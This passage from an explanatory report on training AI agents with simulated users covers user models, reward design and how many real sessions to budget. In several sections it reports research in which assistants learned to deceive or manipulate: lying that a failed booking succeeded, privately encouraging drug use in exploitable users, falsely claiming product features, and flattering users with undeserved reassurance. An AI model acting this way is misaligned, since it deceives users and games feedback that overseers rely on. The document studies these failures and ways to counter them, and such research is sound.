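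Moore and colleagues instead built a simulator around a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each combination. A language model splits the persuader's message into claims, each of which raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs it concerns. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. Another model rated these conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for those with a prompted model. A stricter test compared each simulator's final beliefs with those of a person who had started from similar ones. The average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for the prompted model and 0.151 for another real person, so the three differed little on this test.

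The choice of simulator still matters for training. Of six persuaders, the program that only repeated the claim ranked first or second when prompted models simulated the users, and last when the network did.

Other studies also find that prompted models don't change their minds as people do. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read other participants' messages on three topics. Models given the same people's backgrounds, personalities and starting opinions struggled to reproduce how their views changed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses online discussions in which the original poster confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. New content and assertive language swayed people more, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and were neatly formatted. The models also gave too much weight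 to credibility and too little to emotion. A sales agent trained with them might therefore learn to cite authorities and format its messages neatly.

### When an accurate user model teaches the wrong thing

Better data could correct those errors, but it can't correct a reward that people give by mistake. Suppose customers give an assistant a thumbs-up when it says a booking went through, because they can't see that the booking failed. An accurate user model does the same, so training with it teaches the assistant to lie, and real customers would give the lie a thumbs-up too. Comparing the user model with people wouldn't reveal the problem, because both respond the same way.

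Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. They wrote 28 kinds of situation with 128,000 openings, and language models played the users and rated the replies. Each round trained the assistant on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations with its current version. In the booking task, the tool returned an error, and users tended to react badly if told. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

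In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. The researchers designed the users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but the 2% result suggests a few would be enough for a chatbot to learn it.

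The assistant could target those users because it could tell them apart from the others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when it can't. They trained an emotional-support assistant with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged half of these people to be at fault.

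Before training, the assistant cleared 34% of the authors who were at fault and 61% of those who weren't. Each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised the first figure by 3 to 4 points. If $F$ is the share of at-fault authors it clears, $H$ is the share of the others, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

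Here $d'$ measures how well the assistant separates the two groups, and a lower $c$ means it clears people more readily. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by about 0.5 and did not reduce $d'$. The assistant could still tell who was at fault, but it had become more lenient with everyone, including authors who asked it to be honest. The increase was 11 points for them and 13 for those who made no request. When the assistant could see users' goals during training, it was lenient mostly with the validation-seekers instead, and cleared at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault.

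The mix of simulated users therefore affects how honest the agent becomes, and copying the real population doesn't make the mix safe. If a quarter of real users want validation, a faithful simulation will include them, and roughly that share was enough to make the agent less honest.

Real people reward flattery in short tests. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two assistants on preferences that people had given two years earlier. They then had 530 of the same people compare these assistants with two others, without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the two trained assistants, which were also more flattering, wordier and more inclined to act like a friend. When GPT-4o played each participant, it produced the same overall ranking, so a simulated test would also have favoured the flattering assistants. But GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual choices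 than the overall ranking, and its conversations developed differently from people's.

Users may learn to discount flattery, but this protects them only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user who suspects flattery becomes convinced of something false much less often than a trusting user, but sometimes still does. Blatant flattery is easier to detect in this model, so milder flattery may do more harm.

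### Whose preferences count

Lying about a booking is plainly wrong. Other influence is harder to judge, since people go to tutors and therapists in order to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the agent's actions can alter:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

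The developer has to decide which $\theta$ to use to score each step. Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if a system recommended them. The first recommendation scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. If Bob's preferences at each moment count, three recommendations total +100, and the best policy is to convert him. If his original preferences count, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, the same rule would lead the system to keep steering him back to them.

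Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing the person can pay off |
| The person's at the end | Manipulation can pay off even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | The agent may resist any later change of mind |
| The person's as it would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help them develop further, and may still influence them badly |
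| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at each moment, with no planning ahead | The agent is less capable, and quick tricks such as clickbait still work |
| A version that the developer considers correct | The developer has to decide which values are right |
| Every possible version's, each of which must be at least as satisfied as without the agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

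A developer who trains on end-of-conversation ratings has in effect chosen the second rule, probably without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a perfect rule exists, but point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

### Rewarding something other than approval

The most direct remedy is to reward outcomes, as τ-bench does, so that an agent gets no reward for lying about a booking. But each outcome needs a reliable check, and some, such as exam results, take weeks to appear. The developer also has to choose the outcome carefully, because an agent rewarded for sales can still increase them by changing what customers want.

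Another remedy is to ask users for their judgement after they know the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated shoppers who could learn about a product's features only through a chatbot. A shopper scored −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with more for a lower price. When shoppers rated the chatbot immediately, training raised their ratings while their true scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When shoppers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot, training raised both their ratings and their true scores. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better in a study with real participants.

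The method works because the model that simulates the outcome isn't given the chatbot's sales talk, so the sales talk can't distort the simulation. Simulating the outcome is easy with a table of television features, but much harder with advice about whether to leave a job. Hindsight also corrects users' false beliefs but doesn't undo changes in what they want, so once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will look back and approve of the recommendations.

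A developer can also penalise an agent for changing users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a model that predicts how a recommender would change its users' preferences. Training then penalises the recommender for moving those preferences too far from a baseline, such as the users' initial preferences. In simulation, users' preferences stayed closer to the baseline with the penalised recommenders. But the method has to infer preferences from what people choose, and there is no true record to check them against. A strict penalty would also prevent helpful changes, such as those a therapist helps people make. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits based on how users would want to change. This would allow therapy, but someone has to ask users what they want, and an agent could influence their answers too.

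Finally, someone other than the user can score the conversation. An agent has little information about an outside judge, so it can't tailor its flattery, but human judges cost money and may not know what the user needed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant talked users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's reaction with a rating from a model that wasn't told what the user wanted. This cut the increase in undeserved reassurance for people who had asked for honesty by only about a quarter, probably because the judge could read the user's pleased replies. An outside judge is more useful if it is shown what happened to the booking but not the customer's thanks.

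## Spending a limited budget of real sessions: fine-tuning and final tests

Some errors appear only when real people use the agent, however carefully the developer builds the user model and the reward. The developer therefore needs human sessions to correct the user model, fine-tune the agent and test whether it has improved. Suppose the airline with the booking assistant can afford 2,000 sessions, which would cost $5,000 at the price given earlier.

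### Dividing 2,000 sessions

The developer should set aside sessions for the final test first, because statistical requirements largely determine how many it needs. Suppose the old assistant succeeds with 60% of customers and the developer hopes for 70%. By the earlier formula for comparing success rates, the test needs about 350 sessions with each version, or 700 in all. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take about 2,900 in all, so the developer could not reliably detect a five-point gain even by using every session in the budget for testing.

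There is no established rule for dividing the other 1,300 sessions. A reasonable plan might be:

| Sessions | Who talks to the customer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | The old assistant | Fine-tune the user model |
| 300 | The old assistant | Check the user model, with three people on each of 100 tasks |
| 300 | An assistant trained in simulation | Correct the user model where people react differently to the new behaviour |
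| 400 | The assistant after retraining with the corrected user model | Fine-tune the assistant |
| 700 | The old and final assistants, 350 each | Final test |

The user model gets more of the real sessions than the assistant because a correction to it affects every later simulated conversation, and there may be 100,000 of them. A session that updates the assistant directly has far less effect. The run in the earlier budget used 512 sessions for each of its 200 updates, so 400 sessions would not be enough for one update.

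The developer can use many sessions twice. When a new batch arrives, the developer can first measure how well the user model predicts it and then add it to the training data. The 400 fine-tuning sessions can be added too. The final test has to use separate sessions with new people, because participants from earlier batches have learned how to handle the assistant, and a version chosen for doing well in one set of sessions will usually do slightly worse in the next.

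The third batch may change the plan. If training in simulation has raised the assistant's success from 75% to 90% with simulated customers, but only from 60% to 61% with real ones, fine-tuning the assistant would be premature, and the 400 sessions would be more useful for improving the user model. If the real gain is large, the developer could skip fine-tuning and move those sessions to the final test. With 550 sessions per version, the test could detect a gain as small as eight points instead of ten.

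### From simulation to real sessions

The developer first trains the assistant in simulation until its score with a user model not used in training stops rising, and keeps several earlier versions in case the last one disappoints people.

Deployment then starts small, preferably with paid participants and invented bookings. A program holds back every cancellation and payment until the person confirms it, while the old assistant keeps serving everyone else. A few dozen sessions are usually enough to expose a common fault but not a rare one. If the assistant makes a mistake in 5% of sessions, there is less than a 5% chance that it won't appear in 60 sessions (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If the assistant makes the mistake in 1% of sessions, that chance rises to about 55%.

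Next, the developer updates the assistant on real sessions. GRPO is unsuitable for this, but the assistant can imitate its successful conversations or learn from customers' complaints. Phan and colleagues describe a way to learn more from each conversation. A language model acting as a coach reads the user's reaction to a reply and writes a short note on how to improve the reply. A copy of the agent then rereads the reply with the note, and training gives the most weight to words that the note made more probable. This raised their agent's average score with nine simulated test users from 29.5 to 31.1. However, the coach also saw the training user's private thoughts, which real customers don't supply.

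Fine-tuning on a few hundred sessions can make the assistant worse at whatever those sessions seldom contain, a problem called *forgetting*. If 1% of customers are travelling with a baby, 400 sessions will include about four of them. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, had a similar problem with an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. The part of its network that predicted what the player wanted to build overfitted to the latest houses. The researchers added a penalty for moving away from its earlier predictions. The booking developer could use a similar penalty and add simulated sessions with rare requests to the fine-tuning data.

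Training can also change how an agent behaves on tasks it wasn't trained on. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant on simulated coding conversations, partly so that it would ask more questions. When given questions about short texts, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Rerunning a fixed set of simulated tasks after each update would reveal such changes for a few dollars, if the set includes tasks that the training did not cover.

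### How many real sessions the second stage takes

An older system decided for itself how to mix real and simulated experience. LHUA, which Cao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Dialog Policy Learning with Hindsight and User Modeling*, describe, books cinema tickets as Deep Dyna-Q did. After each real dialogue, a small network called the coordinator chooses how many dialogues $k$, from 1 to 20, the assistant will have with a learned user model. The coordinator's reward is

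$$r_i = \frac{S_i - S_{i-1}}{S_i} \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

where $S_i$ is the assistant's success rate after round $i$. For the first 100 rounds it chose about ten simulated dialogues per real one, which was also the best fixed number in a separate comparison. LHUA made extra successful examples too, by joining the opening of one dialogue to the end of another that had reached the same point.

LHUA succeeded in 75% of dialogues after about 70 real ones, and none of three competing systems reached 75% within 150. But the "real" customer was again the rule-based program from the Deep Dyna-Q experiments. Cao and colleagues also ran 50 test dialogues after every training dialogue. With people, this testing would have required 50 times as many dialogues as the training.

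The 400 sessions in the plan are a guess, because very little has been published on how many real sessions a language-model agent needs after simulation. CollabLLM, AssistanceZero and the assistants in Suh and colleagues' study had no further training after simulation, and their sessions with real people were only tests. Suh and colleagues suggest collecting some human data between periods of simulation but do not say how much. The 200 live calls in Su and Gašić's 2016 experiment updated a network with about 2,600 weights, so they are a poor guide to how many sessions a model with billions of weights needs.

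### One assistant, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a better user model produces an assistant that people prefer. Their main runs all started from the same three-billion-parameter assistant and used the same judges and training algorithm, so only the simulated user differed. All the users in the main comparison were versions of one 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was prompted to write the user's entire side of the conversation. Another continued from real opening messages, and a third did the same with varied personas, such as someone impatient for short answers. The learned user model was fine-tuned on WildChat and also continued from real opening messages.

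The table gives two automatic results for each assistant. The "unseen user" is a second learned user model that was not used to train any of the assistants. It was trained on later WildChat conversations, most of them with newer assistants.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met on WildBench | Score with the unseen user |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Prompted | 53.6% | 73.0 |
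| Prompted, real openings | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| Prompted, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned, real openings | 61.5% | 82.8 |

Personas helped a little. On WildBench, the assistant trained with personas won 51% of comparisons against the one trained with real openings alone, a margin that could easily be chance. With the unseen user, personas added about two points.

A larger prompted simulator did not reliably help. With personas, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave 57.7%, a newer model of the same size 57.5%, and a newer 32-billion-parameter model 59.2%. A larger learned user model did help, as its likelihood scores had suggested. Suh and colleagues think that a stronger assistant writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write. They did not try the strongest commercial models as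 users, so prompting may work better than these results suggest. However, in Phan and colleagues' comparison, training with GPT-5.5 as the user produced a worse agent than training with a learned user model.

For the test with people, 283 participants from Prolific wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one at each turn.

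| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest prompted user, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the simplest prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the simplest prompted user made no detectable difference to people, while training with the fine-tuned user produced a modest but clear gain. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as personal and attentive to context, but it tended to lose comparisons when they wanted something short or in a strict format.

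Only the fine-tuned simulated user in this test began with real opening messages, so fine-tuning is not the only difference between it and the prompted user. On WildBench, adding real openings accounts for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between them. The human result may partly reflect those openings, and a fairer test would have used the prompted user with real openings and personas.

The results also show that a gain with an unseen simulator is weak evidence of a gain with people. Training with the simplest prompted user raised the assistant's score with the unseen user by 12 points, but people noticed no difference. The same judges scored both the training and the test, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. Still, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user came first both in the test and with people.

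Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write the next reply in recorded WildChat conversations. It met 61.0% of WildBench requirements, about the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user (61.5%) and more than those trained with any of the three 14-billion-parameter prompted users in the table. WildBench suits this method because it also asks for one reply to a recorded conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. The people in the study never saw the assistant trained on recordings, which is a pity because this method is the obvious alternative and needs fewer resources.

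The study has other limits. The assistant is tiny by current standards, although an even smaller one showed the same pattern on WildBench. Training conversations had at most five exchanges, all in English. The human test covered only writing, where the fine-tuned user had helped most in the automatic tests, so it provides no evidence about bookings. Each conversation in that test continued from the reply the participant had chosen, so neither assistant conducted a whole conversation, and the test could measure only which reply people liked at each point, not which assistant left them with the better document.

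### How many comparisons a human test needs

The interval around the 58.1% result is about 3.8 points on each side. If every choice were independent and had a clear winner, an interval that narrow would require

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42}{0.038^2} \approx 650$$

choices. Suh and colleagues guarantee only 450 per pair of assistants, from at least 90 people. Ties probably explain much of the difference, because a tie counts as half a win for each side and makes the average less variable.

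At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a test needs about $7.85 \times 0.25 / d^2$ choices to distinguish a win rate from 50%, where $d$ is the distance between them. One person's choices tend to agree with one another, so if each person makes $m$ choices with a correlation of $\rho$, the test needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many. With five choices each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, that is 1.8 times as many.

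| True win rate | Independent choices | People, at five choices each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 70 |
| 58% | 310 | 110 |
| 55% | 790 | 280 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 1,770 |

So about 110 conversations could confirm a preference as strong as the one in the study, far fewer than the 700 in the booking plan. But the booking assistant can't be tested this way, because two assistants can't both change the same ticket, and the test needs to measure whether the customer ends up on the right flight.

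Giving each participant two different bookings, one with each assistant in random order, would save some sessions. This design compares each person with themselves, so differences in how well people explain themselves affect the comparison less. If the correlation between participants' two results is 0.3, the test needs about 500 sessions instead of 700.

### Cooking with a partner trained on 16 games

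Suh and colleagues build on a controlled experiment in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). The experiment used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen, fill pots with onions and earn points for each soup they serve. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a small network to imitate a human player, and the other half to train a second network that stood in for people in simulated tests.

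One agent trained with the imitation model as its partner, while others trained with copies of themselves or with a varied group of agents. These others played very well together, but with the stand-in for people they did much worse than the agent trained with the imitation model. In one kitchen, an agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup while its partner filled the bottom one.

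Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two, and its overall advantage was statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues point out that the imitation model was very poor in the two kitchens where the agent did not score higher. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted. When an agent kept trying to walk through an occupied corner, they learned to keep out of its way, which the stand-in network could not do.

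Training worked best when the agent started with copies of itself and moved gradually to the human model. This supports phasing real sessions into simulated training instead of switching all at once, although the training involved no real people. Carroll and colleagues also suggested periodically collecting new games with the current agent to correct the human model, as the third batch in the booking plan does.

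### CollabLLM and a prompted user that did help

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play the user and trained an eight-billion-parameter assistant. To score a possible reply, their system simulates the next few turns of the conversation. It adds points for a good final result and an engaging exchange, and subtracts points for length. A clarifying question can therefore score well even if it doesn't solve anything immediately. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation.

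In the human test, 201 Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people finished in 10.4% less time. Workers took longest with the third assistant, the original model instructed to ask more questions, and one complained that it repeated the same questions. Conversations averaged 28 minutes and each worker was paid $10, so a test like this costs about $2,000 in pay.

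This gain can be reconciled with the 50.6% result if a prompted user can help under a good reward. Suh and colleagues copied their simplest prompted user's instructions from CollabLLM, but the studies differ in the size of the assistant, the model that played the user, the reward and the test. CollabLLM's reward compared the final document with a real article and penalised length, so training did not depend only on a judge's approval. Its participants also stayed with one assistant throughout, so a good early question had time to improve the outcome. CollabLLM didn't train an assistant with a more realistic user, so it can't show whether one would have helped more.

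### AssistanceZero and 18 recorded building sessions

In AssistanceZero's version of Minecraft, a player sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer the plan from what the player builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building in 18 sessions, half of them with an expert human helper, and used the recordings to compare several models of the player.

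Models that only maximised the reward built much faster than people, finishing the house within ten minutes, when people had completed 80% of it. A model that imitated the recordings predicted people's individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated and it had built only 41% by then. Combining imitation with planning raised this to 75% but made the predictions slightly worse. The combined models also tended to produce the best assistants, another case where the model that best predicted the next step was not the best training partner.

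In the human test, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant that imitated the expert's recordings, and with the expert. For helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant removed the others. The test supports the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the value of the user model, because the two assistants differed in both their data and how they learned.

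Eighteen sessions were enough because the player could only move, place a block or break one, and because much of the agent's skill came from planning. Training an agent for customers who can type anything will take many more sessions.

### What would count as passing

An agent passes the final test if it achieves better outcomes and better ratings than its predecessor with people who played no part in training. Both agents have to take the same test. UserRL's test with students did not include the predecessor.

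For the booking assistant, the main outcome is whether the airline's records show the flight the customer wanted at a price they had accepted. The developer should write down this measure and the required gain before the test, to avoid picking whichever result looks best afterwards. If the old assistant succeeds in 60% of 350 sessions and the new one in 70% of another 350, the gain is 10 points with a 95% interval of about 3 to 17, and the new assistant passes. Simulated customers can't replace this test, because the success rates that Phan and colleagues measured with purpose-built user models were up to 10.3 points away from the rate with people, an error as large as the gain itself.

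Ratings and outcomes may not improve together. If ratings rise but correct bookings don't, the assistant may have learned to reassure people, and it fails the test. If correct bookings rise but ratings fall, it may be asking too many questions. Measuring how much time people spend would help to check this. Of the four studies with people, the Overcooked test has strong evidence on outcomes and Suh and colleagues' study has strong evidence on preferences, while CollabLLM and AssistanceZero measured both ratings and effort. None of the four tested people who actually needed to catch a flight.

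An assistant can pass the test overall without being better for everyone. If 10% of the participants speak a particular dialect, each version will serve only about 35 of them, and the interval for their gain will extend roughly 22 points on either side of the estimate. The test could miss a serious decline for that group, so the developer would have to deliberately recruit more of its members.
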